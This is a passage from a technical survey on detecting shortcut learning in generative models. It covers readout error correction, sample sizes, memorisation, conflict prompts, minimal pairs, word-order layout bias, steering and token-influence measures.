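$$m = (a+b-1)\,p + (1-b)$$

If both kinds of error have the same probability $e$, this becomes $m = e + (1-2e)p$. With $e=0.05$, a true rate of 40 percent gives a measured rate of 41 percent, which hardly matters. The effect is much larger near zero. A model that follows the shortcut on 1 percent of prompts would have a measured rate of 5.9 percent, and one that never follows it would still show 5 percent. The measured difference between two rates is a tenth smaller than the true difference.

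Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$\hat p = \frac{m+b-1}{a+b-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and the same algebra holds for any yes-or-no readout. Unequal error rates move the point where the bias changes direction. In the paper's example, a judge wrongly accepts 30 percent of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct ones. Its raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75 percent and too low when it is above.

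The correction depends on accurate estimates of $a$ and $b$, which may differ from one model to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. Any mismatch biases the comparison between the models, and this bias grows as $1/(a+b-1)$, so it is worse for weak judges. On a set of biology questions, a judge's value of $a+b-1$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models in that subject could produce a confident estimate that ranks the better model below the worse one.

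These studies concern text, but an image readout could have the same problem if a generator produces blurry shapes early in training and sharp ones later. Researchers who compare generators, or stages of training in one generator, should therefore label some pictures from each. They should also check the readout separately on agreeing and conflicting prompts, because a readout that is less accurate on blue circles than on red ones would bias the comparison that reveals a shortcut.

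### How many pictures to score

Even if the readout makes no errors, a rate measured from a sample of pictures is uncertain. For $n$ independent pictures, the standard error of a rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 100 pictures and a rate of 0.40, this is about 0.05, so the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.30 to 0.50. A second prompt with a rate of 0.50, also measured from 100 pictures, would not be clearly different, because the standard error of the difference is 0.07. With 400 pictures per prompt, that standard error falls to 0.035, and the same gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

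The hand-labelled pictures add uncertainty of their own. Lee and colleagues combine the sources in one formula. If people have labelled $k_1$ correct and $k_0$ incorrect pictures to estimate $a$ and $b$, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{a+b-1}\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}+\frac{(1-\hat p)^2\,b(1-b)}{k_0}+\frac{\hat p^2\,a(1-a)}{k_1}}$$

Suppose 1,000 pictures are scored, the measured rate is 0.41, the false positive and false negative rates are both 5 percent, and each error rate is estimated from 100 labelled pictures. The standard error of the corrected rate is then 0.025, compared with 0.016 for the raw rate. Beyond a certain point, labelling more pictures reduces the error more than generating more.

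Benchmarks spread their samples over many prompts instead. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* describes scoring one picture per prompt during training and averaging four afterwards. This can give a stable average over a long list of prompts, but only a rough estimate for any single prompt. With four pictures and a rate of 0.40, the standard error would be about 0.24. Generating more pictures from one model also doesn't replace the repeated training runs that Sethi and colleagues' results make necessary.

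### Coarse rules and exact ones

With a reliable readout, researchers can measure how precisely a model has learned a rule. Han and colleagues did this with the sun drawings and three other kinds of drawings, each with a coarse rule and a fine one. All their models were unconditional, meaning they were trained without captions, so the experiments test whether a model learns relations between parts of a picture but not how it would respond to words.

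In the sun drawing, let $l_1$ be the horizontal distance from the sun to the pole, $h_1$ the height of the sun above the top of the pole, $h_2$ the height of the pole, and $l_2$ the length of the shadow. The fine rule is $l_1h_2=l_2h_1$, which holds when the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow lie on a straight line.

Han and colleagues generated 2,000 pictures for each task. To test the fine rule, they fitted a straight line to the measured quantities and computed $R^2$, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on that line.

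| Drawing | Coarse rule | Fine rule | Unreadable | Coarse violations | $R^2$ | $R^2$ with classifier guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | sun and shadow on opposite sides | $l_1h_2=l_2h_1$ | 30.15% | 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Two rectangles | nearer one is taller | heights follow an exact formula in the distances | 40.45% | 0 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Two touching circles | different radii | radii in the ratio $\sqrt2$ | 41.75% | 0 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
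| Two squares | upper one is smaller | sides in the ratio 1.5 | 24.90% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Finding only one coarse violation is less impressive than it seems, because some of these rules are hard to break. Two measured radii will almost never be exactly equal, so nearly any picture of two circles passes. Breaking the rule about the sun would require a layout that never occurred in training. The counts also cover only readable pictures, which leaves about 1,190 for the rectangles. Zero violations among them put the true rate below roughly 0.25 percent with 95 percent confidence, but the unreadable 40 percent might contain more.

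The failure on the fine rules looks more robust. For the sun drawing, $R^2$ rose from 0.19 after 200 passes through the training data to 0.85 after 400, then stayed there up to 4,000. Larger networks, ten times as many training images and a higher resolution brought no clear improvement. Only ten of the 2,000 pictures came within 1 percent of the exact ratio, but that figure is less informative than $R^2$, since a one-pixel error in a ten-pixel shadow is already 10 percent. The same readout gave an $R^2$ near 1 on the training images, so measurement error can't account for most of the gap.

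Han and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They consider a picture made of patches in which one patch has size $\zeta$ and another has size $1-\zeta$, so the hidden rule is that the two sizes add up to one. For any noisy version of the picture there is an ideal direction in which to denoise it, and the rule forces the contributions of the two patches to add up to a known number. The error is the average squared distance from that number,

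$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\psi_t(x_t)-\frac{\alpha_t}{\beta_t^2}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\psi_t(x_t)$ is the sum that the network produces for the noisy picture $x_t$, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are the amounts of picture and noise at step $t$. For a two-layer network, they prove a lower bound on this error at any point where training can settle. The bound stays above zero if the patches have many more dimensions than the network has neurons. In the simplest case, with one linear neuron per patch, the sum is wrong on average and also varies from picture to picture.

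This result is limited because the network in the proof processes each patch without seeing the other. Independent noise in the two patches then makes the sum vary, and training cannot remove that variation. The networks in the experiments can compare distant parts of a picture, so the theorem doesn't show that they have to fail. Han and colleagues note that a model with a perfect estimate of the data distribution would reproduce the rule.

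They then tried to fix the problem with classifier guidance, in which a separate classifier steers each denoising step towards pictures it classifies as correct. This raised $R^2$ in all four tasks, but by no more than 0.10. Discarding generated pictures that a classifier rejected gave similar gains. Both methods depend on the weak classifiers described earlier and require knowing the fine rule in advance.

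In the shapes dataset, "blue" is a category, so checking whether a shape is blue is closer to testing a coarse rule. If the captions also gave exact sizes, a readout that only sorted shapes into "large" and "small" would miss the kind of error that Han and colleagues found.

### Learning the rule or copying the examples

A model can also score well by reproducing training pictures, as Jeong and colleagues' counting models did on small datasets. Han and colleagues checked for this by comparing each of their ten nearly exact sun drawings with its nearest neighbours in the training set on four lengths and the colours of the three elements. They found clear differences, so these drawings were probably not copies.

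*The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) mainly studies copying. Its pictures are six-by-six grids of black and white pixels, divided into groups of $G$ pixels. A parity rule requires every group to contain an even number of black pixels. Changing a single pixel breaks the rule, and larger groups make it harder to learn. The models again had no captions.

The model outputs continuous numbers, while the training data contain only $-1$ and $+1$, so Wang, Finn and Liu count a picture as invalid if any pixel is further than a small threshold, such as 0.1, from both values. They then round the pixels, test whether each group follows the rule, and look for an identical picture in the training set. Each output is therefore classed as invalid, wrong, correct and new, or correct and copied.

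The rule-learning time is the first training step at which more than 90 percent of generated pictures are reliably correct, and the copying time is the first at which more than 10 percent reliably match a training picture. The table shows when models trained on 4,096 pictures learned the rule, and the chance that a random grid satisfies it.

| Group size $G$ | Random grids that obey the rule | Steps to learn the rule |
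|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0004% | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.02% | about 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.2% | about 100,000 |
| 6 | 1.6% | unreliable |
| 9 | 6.25% | not within 1,000,000 |
| 18 | 25% | not within 1,000,000 |
| 36 | 50% | not within 1,000,000 |

The middle column shows why raw accuracy can be misleading. With one group of 36 pixels, a model that has learned nothing about parity still gets half its pictures right.

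The copying time hardly depended on the rule. It depended on the number of training pictures $N$, and for their main model the fit was

$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 35\,N^{1.14}$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.94 over 34 training runs. For 4,096 pictures this gives about 460,000 steps, and doubling the dataset multiplies the time by about 2.2. Between the two times, the model produces pictures that are both correct and new. With $G=3$ this period is long. With $G=6$ it can disappear, since the models failed to learn the rule from 1,024 or 2,048 pictures but did learn it from 4,096 or more, when copying started later.

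For groups of nine or more, even the largest model did not learn the rule, yet rule accuracy still rose late in training. Wang, Finn and Liu attribute that rise entirely to copying. Someone who looked only at rule accuracy could have mistaken the rise for slow progress on a hard rule.

The constants in the formula are specific to this model and these tiny pictures. When Wang, Finn and Liu trained models that generate one pixel at a time, the number of steps before copying began was again roughly proportional to $N$, but far smaller, at about $2.1\,N^{0.97}$. The difficulty of a rule also depended on more than the number of pixels it involved. A rule that fixed the total number of white pixels in the grid was about as quick to learn as parity with groups of two.

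Counting only exact matches can miss earlier or partial copying. In the same experiments, pictures that were both new and correct moved closer to their nearest training pictures well before exact copies became common. For groups of up to 12 pixels, most of the correct groups had also occurred in training, so the new pictures were largely new arrangements of familiar parts. Recording the distance to the nearest training picture as well as the share of exact matches is therefore useful.

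A copying rate also needs a baseline, because a perfect generator will sometimes produce a training picture by chance. Suppose the shapes dataset contains 250 blue circles, each 20 pixels across, at random whole-pixel positions in a picture 64 pixels wide. That allows 2,025 positions, so a generator that had learned the true rule would match a training picture about 12 percent of the time. A model that only reproduced those 250 pictures would match every time, and its rule accuracy on "a blue circle" would still be 100 percent. Researchers therefore need to report the copying rate next to rule accuracy. Results on a held-out combination are easier to interpret, because the training set contains no correct picture to copy.

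## Prompts that separate the true rule from a shortcut

Even a perfect readout gives a misleading score if the prompts don't separate the rival rules. Test sets usually consist of new captions drawn the same way as the training captions, and a shortcut by definition does well on those. At $q=0.95$, for example, a model that always draws the usual colour scores 95 percent, which could be mistaken for the score of a good model that makes occasional errors.

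Testing on more captions of the same kind doesn't help. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, explain why with a standard result from learning theory. Take a rule that someone could write down in $k$ bits and that makes no mistakes on $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

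$$\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 0.7 percent. It holds for every rule that fits the training data, including a shortcut, and is tighter for shorter rules. A shortcut shorter than the true rule therefore has the better guarantee on ordinary test data, but it has no guarantee on other data. The result covers rules that give one answer per input, not generators that sample, but a generator's good score on ordinary prompts also doesn't guarantee that it will do well on other prompts.

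Researchers therefore need prompts for which the rival rules predict different pictures. Some kinds of prompts show much more precisely than others which cue caused an error.

### Held-out combinations

Suppose the training set contains green circles and blue squares but no green squares. Under the true rule, the prompt "a green square" produces a green square. A model that has only stored the training classes would draw something close to one of them, such as a green circle or a blue square. A failure doesn't show which word caused it. A blue square, for example, could come from a shape-word shortcut, from memorisation, or from stopping training too early.

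Park and colleagues observed the third possibility when they followed a held-out combination through training. Besides the experiment with red triangles and missing colour words, they ran a longer series on circles of two colours and two sizes. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and the test was to draw a small blue one. The "prompt" was a short list of numbers giving the size and the amounts of red, green and blue, so a text encoder couldn't cause any errors.

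They wanted to know what determines how fast a model learns each attribute. Their answer is a quantity they call concept signal. If $G$ is the drawing program and $z_i$ is one of its attributes, the concept signal of that attribute is

$$\sigma_i=\left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

which measures how much the picture changes when the attribute does. Park and colleagues raised the signal for colour by moving the training colours from a greyish red and a greyish blue to a strong red and a strong blue, and the signal for size by making the large and small circles differ more. The stronger the signal, the fewer training steps the model needed to get that attribute right in 80 percent of its pictures of the held-out class.

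An imbalance between the two signals led to systematic errors early in training. The prompt for a small blue circle first produced small red circles when size had the stronger signal, and large blue circles when colour did. The model got the attribute with the stronger signal right and took the other from a training class, an error Park and colleagues call concept memorization. Later in training, the outputs shifted quite suddenly towards small blue circles. With a large imbalance this shift came much later, so a researcher who had stopped training early would have seen what looked like a stable shortcut. Testing several checkpoints from the same run is safer than testing only one.

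Incomplete captions had a more lasting effect. In the triangle experiment, which used 1,000 images per class, masking the word "red" in more captions meant the model needed more steps to reach 80 percent accuracy on blue triangles. Park and colleagues summarise this with a simple model in which training pulls the triangle's colour towards $1-0.01\alpha$, where 1 is blue, 0 is red and $\alpha$ is the percentage of masked captions. At 50 percent masking, the target is halfway between the two colours, which fits the purple triangles they observed. They chose the formula to match the learning curves, so it does not explain why the effect occurs.

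Leaving a combination out of the training data doesn't by itself cause failure. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) removed one of 54 combinations from an otherwise balanced dataset, and their models still drew it reliably when prompted. Failures on held-out combinations are more informative when the researcher has also planted a correlation that predicts what the wrong picture should look like.

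### Conflict prompts and the shortcut rate

Conflict prompts make that prediction explicit. For "a blue circle", the true rule predicts blue and the shape-word shortcut predicts red.

Two numbers are needed to describe the result. Rule accuracy is the share of outputs that satisfy the true rule. The shortcut rate is the share of outputs on conflict prompts that match the shortcut's prediction. With $N$ outputs, and $s(c_j)$ as the shortcut's prediction for the prompt $c_j$,

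$$\text{shortcut rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[x_j \text{ matches } s(c_j)\big]$$

The two rates need not add up to 100 percent, because a wrong output may follow neither rule. Imagine three models that each draw 40 blue circles in 100 attempts:

| | Blue circle | Red circle | Purple circle | Blue triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| Model B | 40 | 8 | 52 | 0 |
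| Model C | 40 | 5 | 0 | 55 |

Models A, B and C all have a rule accuracy of 40 percent, but their shortcut rates are 58, 8 and 5 percent. Only model A's outputs mostly match what the shape-word shortcut predicts. Model B seems to blend the two cues. Model C gets the colour right and the shape wrong, so it may have learned a different shortcut that links "blue" to triangles, which a test of colour alone would miss.

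Yang and colleagues used a shortcut rate in this way for language models. Their two models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. Both used the same kind of six-layer network, but one read the whole written-out computation, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, while the other, a recursive model, read only the sub-problem it was working on. The researchers added signals that matched the final answer throughout training and appeared only in the full computation.

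In one version, a sub-expression returns a digit $z$, and the task is to compute the last digit of $z^4+y$. During training, the program always chose $y$ so that the answer was $z$. For example, if $z$ is 3, $z^4$ ends in 1 and $y$ is 2, so the answer is 3. A model could get this right by doing the arithmetic or by just copying $z$. At test time, the program chose $y$ independently of $z$. If $z$ is 3 and $y$ is 6, the correct answer is 7, but copying $z$ gives 3.

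The table gives results for all six signals, with 300 ordinary and 300 conflicting expressions for each. The first four columns of figures are for the model that was given the full computation.

| Planted signal | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, conflicting (%) | Shortcut rate (%) | Neither rule, at least (%) | Recursive model's accuracy, conflicting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A returned digit that can be copied | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 0.3 | 87.3 |
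| A number inside a hidden step | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 0.4 | 86.0 |
| Sum of the first three returned values | 100.0 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 1.7 | 95.7 |
| Sum of the last three returned values | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 19.3 | 99.7 |
| Sum of the positions where a zero appears | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 15.6 | 97.0 |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

Near-perfect accuracy on ordinary expressions did not reveal any of this. The fourth row shows why the shortcut rate is needed as well as accuracy. Accuracy was only 1 percent, but about a fifth of the answers matched neither the correct result nor the planted signal, so the shortcut accounts for only about 80 percent of the answers. In the last row, the answer is true or false, so every wrong answer counts as a shortcut answer, and the baseline is the 50 percent that guessing would give. In the other rows, a random digit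 would match the signal about 10 percent of the time.

The recursive model's results show that the conflicting expressions were not simply too hard, but not how often language models learn shortcuts in practice. The planted signals matched the answer in every training example, so using them never led to an error in training. Yang and colleagues also left out designs in which the recursive model could also recover the signal.

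### Changing or omitting one word

A conflict prompt shows that the colour is wrong, and a minimal pair, which is two prompts that differ in one word, shows which word changes the colour. Ideally, both images in the pair are generated from the same starting noise. The next table also includes the earlier mixed rule, in which only triangles ignore the colour word.

| Change in the prompt | True rule | Shape-word shortcut | Triangles always blue |
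|---|---|---|---|
| red circle to blue circle | red to blue | stays red | red to blue |
| red triangle to blue triangle | red to blue | stays blue | stays blue |
| blue circle to blue triangle | stays blue | red to blue | stays blue |
| red circle to red triangle | stays red | red to blue | red to blue |

The mixed rule matches the true one in the first and third rows, so testing only those two pairs would not distinguish the two rules. All four pairs are therefore worth running.

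Deleting a word is harder to interpret, because the true rule may not determine the correct output. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) studied this case with handwritten digits in ten colours. They trained conditional diffusion models on three versions of the data: one with every pair of digit and colour equally common, one with all pairs present but some more common than others, and one with some pairs missing.

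They then generated pictures in two ways. One was to give the model the digit and the colour together. The other was to run it once with only the digit $c_1$, once with only the colour $c_2$ and once with neither, and to combine the results at each denoising step:

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c_1)+\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c_2)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

Each term is the direction in which a small change to the picture makes it more probable. If the model treats digit and colour as independent, both methods should give the same pictures. Gaudi and colleagues also measured dependence directly. They used the diffusion model as a classifier and compared its joint estimate of both attributes with the product of its separate estimates:

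$$\mathrm{JSD}=\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{JS}}\left(p_\theta(c_1,c_2\mid x)\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(c_1\mid x)\,p_\theta(c_2\mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Training pairs | Correct with both attributes given (%) | Correct with separate attributes combined (%) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 99.98 | 98.15 | 0.16 |
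| All present, unequal | 99.98 | 86.10 | 0.30 |
| Some missing | 33.14 | 7.40 | 2.75 |

The ordering is clear, but the 2.75 in the last column must be on some other scale, because a standard Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions can't exceed 1 bit. The figures are best used to rank the models.

Whether the second row shows a shortcut depends on the definition. *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them* (2025), a workshop version of the work, defines spuriousness in generators by whether a model can compose attributes faithfully, and by that standard it does. But when the prompt gave both attributes, the model was right 99.98 percent of the time, so the digit almost never led to the wrong colour. The dependence appeared when the prompt left out an attribute. If most fours in the training data are green, a model that fits the data well should draw mostly green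 fours when the prompt doesn't specify a colour. That is an error only if the intended rule calls for all colours equally, as in Gaudi and colleagues' set-up. The third row is stronger evidence of a problem, since the models failed even on complete prompts.

The remedy penalises the difference between the joint prediction and the combined one during training. Accuracy for combined attributes rose from 86.10 to 99.95 percent when pairs were unequally common in training, and from 7.40 to 52.38 percent when some pairs were missing. The colours also became more varied when only the digit was given. For the digit four, colour entropy rose from 1.71 to 2.63 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for ten equally common colours. The gain was much smaller on photographs of celebrities. After training without smiling men, the standard model produced them on 2.5 percent of attempts and the penalised model on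 8.6 percent.

Another approach is to correct a model that has already been trained. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, fine-tune it with a weight $w$ for each combination, equal to the probability the combination would have if its attributes were independent divided by its actual probability. At $q=0.95$ a blue circle would get a weight of 10 and a red circle about 0.53. The fine-tuned network learns to predict

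$$\hat\epsilon+\eta\,w\,(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon)$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the original model's estimate of the noise, $\epsilon$ is the true noise and $\eta$ is a step size. On synthetic data this predicted noise about as well as training from scratch on the corrected distribution. The method assumes that every combination occurs at least sometimes, so it offers no guarantee at $q=1$.

### Rewording and reversing the prompt

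Under the true rule, prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning, such as "a blue circle" and "here is a blue circle", should produce the same distribution of pictures. The shape-word shortcut also predicts no change, so this test can't detect it. The test can detect rules that depend on a word's position, such as taking the colour from the second word. Wang and colleagues found that one extra filler word made the accuracy of their T5-based model collapse, although it had learned the original task almost perfectly. The comparison is only fair if both wordings occurred in training.

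Changing the order of the words in a prompt can test whether a model ignores word order. Swapping the two objects in "a red square above a blue circle" changes the meaning, so under the true rule they should trade places in the picture. A model that treats the prompt as an unordered collection of words would draw the same thing both times. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with a version of their model that received no information about word positions. It could not tell the two prompts apart, and it did much worse at arranging the objects and giving each one its own colour.

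In other prompts the order makes no difference to the meaning. "A cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat" both allow either animal to be on the left. A model that uses the order of mention as a guide to layout will put the cat on the left for one prompt and on the right for the other. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Layout*, tested nine large image models for this habit. For each model they counted the pictures with the first-mentioned object on the left, $N_L$, and on the right, $N_R$, and computed

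$$100\cdot\left|\frac{N_L-N_R}{N_L+N_R}\right|$$

which is 0 for an even split. Scores ran from 52.6 for SDXL to 91.6 for Qwen-Image, meaning that between 76 and 96 percent of the pictures had the same layout. The first-mentioned object tended to be on the left.

They also wrote 400 pairs of conflict prompts about scenes with a fixed left-right order. On a clock face, for example, the 9 is on the left and the 3 is on the right, whichever the prompt mentions first. A model following the true rule would be equally accurate for both word orders, while a model relying only on order of mention would score 100 percent when that order matches the scene and 0 percent when it doesn't.

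| Model | Order matches the scene (%) | Order reversed (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 83.3 | 23.6 | 53.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.8 | 28.2 | 55.0 |
| DALL-E 3 | 87.7 | 18.2 | 53.0 |
| Midjourney v7 | 90.2 | 21.7 | 56.0 |
| Kling-v2 | 93.6 | 14.1 | 53.9 |
| GPT-Image | 79.5 | 15.3 | 47.4 |

All nine models average between 47 and 56 percent across the two kinds of prompts. A model that had learned nothing about clocks and put the first-mentioned object on the left 85 percent of the time would score 85 percent on the matching prompts and 15 percent on the others, for an average of 50. The nine models' high scores on the matching prompts therefore seem to come mostly from word order and hardly at all from anything they learned about the scene.

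These percentages count only pictures that show every object in a clear layout. Every error among them puts the objects the wrong way round, so the shortcut rate on the reversed prompts is 100 minus the accuracy, or about 72 to 86 percent. Human labels for a sample of pictures showed the same gap, with 82.0 percent correct for matching prompts and 9.2 percent for reversed ones. The nine models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better.

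Zhang and colleagues found that captions in large collections of web images also tend to mention the object on the left first. The models' habit of placing the first-mentioned object on the left would then be a natural counterpart of a planted correlation. The habit was weaker when the models edited an existing picture, where the objects already had fixed positions. In that setting, reversing the order of mention lowered scores by 4 to 15 percentage points.

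### Failed prompts and missing abilities

A model that fails all of these tests may still be able to draw the right picture. The prompt reaches the drawing network through an encoder or a set of embedding layers, and a fault there can keep the network from using something it has learned. Park and colleagues tested this on their small blue circles by saving copies of the model throughout training and prompting each copy in three ways.

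The ordinary prompt gave the numbers for a small blue circle. In some of five training runs it began to work after about 8,000 steps, reaching nearly 100 percent accuracy, and in others it never did. The second method exaggerated the colour in the prompt, moving it from the muted blue used in training towards a pure blue. The third changed the vector $h$ that the network computes from the prompt, by adding some of the direction for blue and subtracting some of the direction for large:

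$$h'=h+\alpha\,h_{\text{blue}}-\beta\,h_{\text{large}}$$

Both interventions worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. This was also when the outputs turned away from the nearest training class.

Park and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to combine colour and size, and later learns to connect this ability to the prompt. To support this, they copied the layers that process the prompt from the end of a successful run into earlier copies of the same model. With these layers, the model responded to the ordinary prompt from about the point in training when the interventions had started to work.

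The interventions failed before about 6,000 training steps, so they can't produce small blue circles from just any network. This counts against the objection that the interventions supply the answer themselves. That objection is a concern particularly because Park and colleagues tried several strengths and, for the exaggerated prompts, reported the best. The researchers saw a similar gap in photographs of faces. A model trained without any women in hats never drew them reliably from the prompt in two million steps, but changes to its internal vectors did produce them.

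Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compared prompts and interventions across several kinds of defective training data. Each picture shows one coloured shape partly covering another, with a caption such as "a red triangle behind a green square". Three shapes and three colours, with no colour repeated within a picture, give 54 combinations, and the balanced dataset has 1,000 images of each. They trained four models per condition and scored 100 pictures at a time with classifiers that were 96.6 percent accurate on hand-labelled outputs.

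Their intervention, called steering, is stronger than Park and colleagues'. They freeze the model, collect pictures $x_0$ of the target combination, and search for a vector $v$ that helps the network remove noise from them:

$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y,v)\rVert^2$$

Here $y$ is the starting prompt. Steering adds the vector to either the encoded prompt or the network's narrowest layer. The table compares the ordinary prompt with steering on the encoded prompt, which was usually more reliable than steering on the narrowest layer.

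| Training data | Accuracy by prompt | Accuracy by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | above 90% | above 90% |
| Only the target combination missing | high | similar |
| One attribute value in fewer than about 1% of images | drops sharply | drops less sharply |
| No squares in front | fails | above 50% |
| Captions name fewer than two of the four attributes | below 30% | below 30%, but better than the prompt |
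| Blue and circle always together in the back shape | fails to separate them | moderately high |

As an attribute value, such as red for the back shape, became rarer, accuracy fell only gradually until the value appeared in about 1 percent of the images, or roughly 540 of 54,000. Below that threshold, accuracy fell quickly.

The last row is the closest to the planted correlation at $q=1$. In the training images, the back shape was blue if and only if it was a circle, and the test prompts asked for blue triangles, blue squares and circles in other colours. Prompts couldn't separate the two attributes, but steering often could, so the model had not fused them completely. When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues added some blue shapes that weren't circles to the training images, accuracy on those shapes rose quickly. Accuracy on circles that weren't blue tended to improve too, although the added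 images contained none.

Incomplete captions did more damage. If the captions never mentioned the colour of the back shape, for instance, a model prompted for a particular colour did about as well as chance on it, though it drew the other attributes correctly. Steering helped only a little. The pictures still contained every colour, but nothing linked those colours to words.

Steering results call for caution because the vector is fitted to pictures of the target. The vector for the encoded prompt has 5,120 adjustable numbers and may add information that no prompt could carry. Success shows that the frozen network can draw the combination when given the right input, but it doesn't show that the model has learned what the words mean. Failure is also inconclusive, since another intervention might have worked.

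A model that draws a red circle for "a blue circle" departs from the true rule, even if steering its inner layers would produce a blue one. Such interventions help explain the failure and choose a remedy. If steering recovers the blue circle, better captions or changes to the layers that process the prompt may be enough, but a network that has never learned to draw one needs different training pictures.

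## Measuring a token's influence by changing the prompt

A minimal pair shows whether a word changes the picture. Comparing one word with another takes a number. Token influence is the change in a stated feature of the output when one prompt token, or its embedding, changes, averaged over random seeds that stay the same for both prompts. Let $x(c,s)$ be the picture the model draws from prompt $c$ and seed $s$, and let $f$ be the feature, for example 1 if the readout finds red and 0 otherwise. If $c'$ is the prompt after the change, the influence over $S$ seeds is

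$$I=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big[f(x(c,s))-f(x(c',s))\big]$$

The number measures one token's influence on one feature. In a model that follows the true rule, "blue" has a large influence on colour and none on shape.

Fixed seeds make the estimate more precise. With 100 unrelated pictures per prompt and red rates of 0.40 and 0.50, the standard error of the difference was 0.07. Suppose instead that both prompts use the same 100 seeds, and changing the prompt turns 12 pictures red and 2 red pictures another colour. The difference is still 0.10, but its standard error is only 0.036, about what 400 unrelated pictures per prompt would give. If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, the seed must fix that noise too.

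Averaging over seeds can hide changes that cancel out. If a filler word moves the circle left on half the seeds and equally far right on the others, its average influence on position is zero even though every picture changed. The flip rate, which is the share of seeds on which the feature changes, detects these changes.

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this design in *ShapeLex* to test models that turn descriptions into time series. For each of three datasets, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that differed in one phrase, kept the seed and other settings fixed, and checked the output with a separate detector. Their own model produced the requested shape in 83.1 percent of cases and the requested duration in 67.3 percent, compared with 69.4 and 52.1 percent for the best rival. These success rates can overstate influence, because a model that drew a sharp drop for every prompt would succeed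 whenever the edit asked for one. It therefore also matters how often the requested feature appeared before the edit.

### Choosing what to measure

For shortcuts, the obvious feature to measure is an attribute from the readout, because the rival rules predict colour and shape. A yes-or-no attribute can miss partial effects, such as a blue that shifts towards purple but stays within the readout's range for blue. Recording the hue as a number avoids this.

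A readout can also register a flip when the new picture is ruined. *LOCUS* (2026) measures flip rates for pairs such as "a red car" and "a blue car", and a frame of solid blue would pass the colour check. The paper therefore counts a flip only if the new picture stays similar enough to the original, judged by comparing the two images' CLIP vectors.

Distances between whole pictures detect changes nobody thought to look for, but they don't identify them. Suppose a circle covers 314 pixels. Changing "red" to "blue" alters only those pixels if the circle stays in place, while a filler word that only moves the circle to an empty part of the picture alters about 628. By this measure the filler word matters twice as much as the colour word, although the true rule allows any position. Distances between embeddings, such as CLIP vectors, are usually less sensitive to small shifts, but it is harder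 to tell which features they reflect.

Distances are more useful when the prompt also specifies where the change should occur. Wei and colleagues divided the average change inside the edited interval by the average change outside it. The ratio was 3.28 for their model and 2.11 for the best competing model, so their model changed the rest of the series less, relative to the change inside the interval.

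The cheapest measure skips the finished picture and compares the network's noise estimates for the two prompts on the same noisy input:

$$D_t=\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c')\rVert^2$$

This measurement takes two evaluations of the network and no readout. The result depends heavily on the noise level $t$, since even a model that follows the true rule may barely respond to the colour word once the colour is visible in the input. We also can't tell from a large $D_t$ which feature will change, or whether the change will last through the remaining steps. The measurement is a good way to screen many tokens before generating pictures for the interesting ones.

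### Deletion, replacement and masking

To measure a word's influence, researchers can delete it, replace it with another word, or mask it with a placeholder. Each method compares the original prompt with a different baseline, and the measured influence can differ a lot between them.

A hypothetical model always draws the colour named in the prompt. Some of its training captions omit the colour, and 95 percent of its training circles are red, so when the prompt is just "a circle", it draws a red one 95 percent of the time. The table shows the colour word's influence on the chance of getting the colour it names.

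| Prompt | Change | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| a red circle | "red" becomes "blue" | 1.00 |
| a red circle | delete "red" | 0.05 |
| a blue circle | "blue" becomes "red" | 1.00 |
| a blue circle | delete "blue" | 0.95 |

Deleting "red" from the prompt makes the word look almost irrelevant because the model would have generated red without it. Replacing "red" with another color measures whether the output follows the word, which is what a shortcut test is for.

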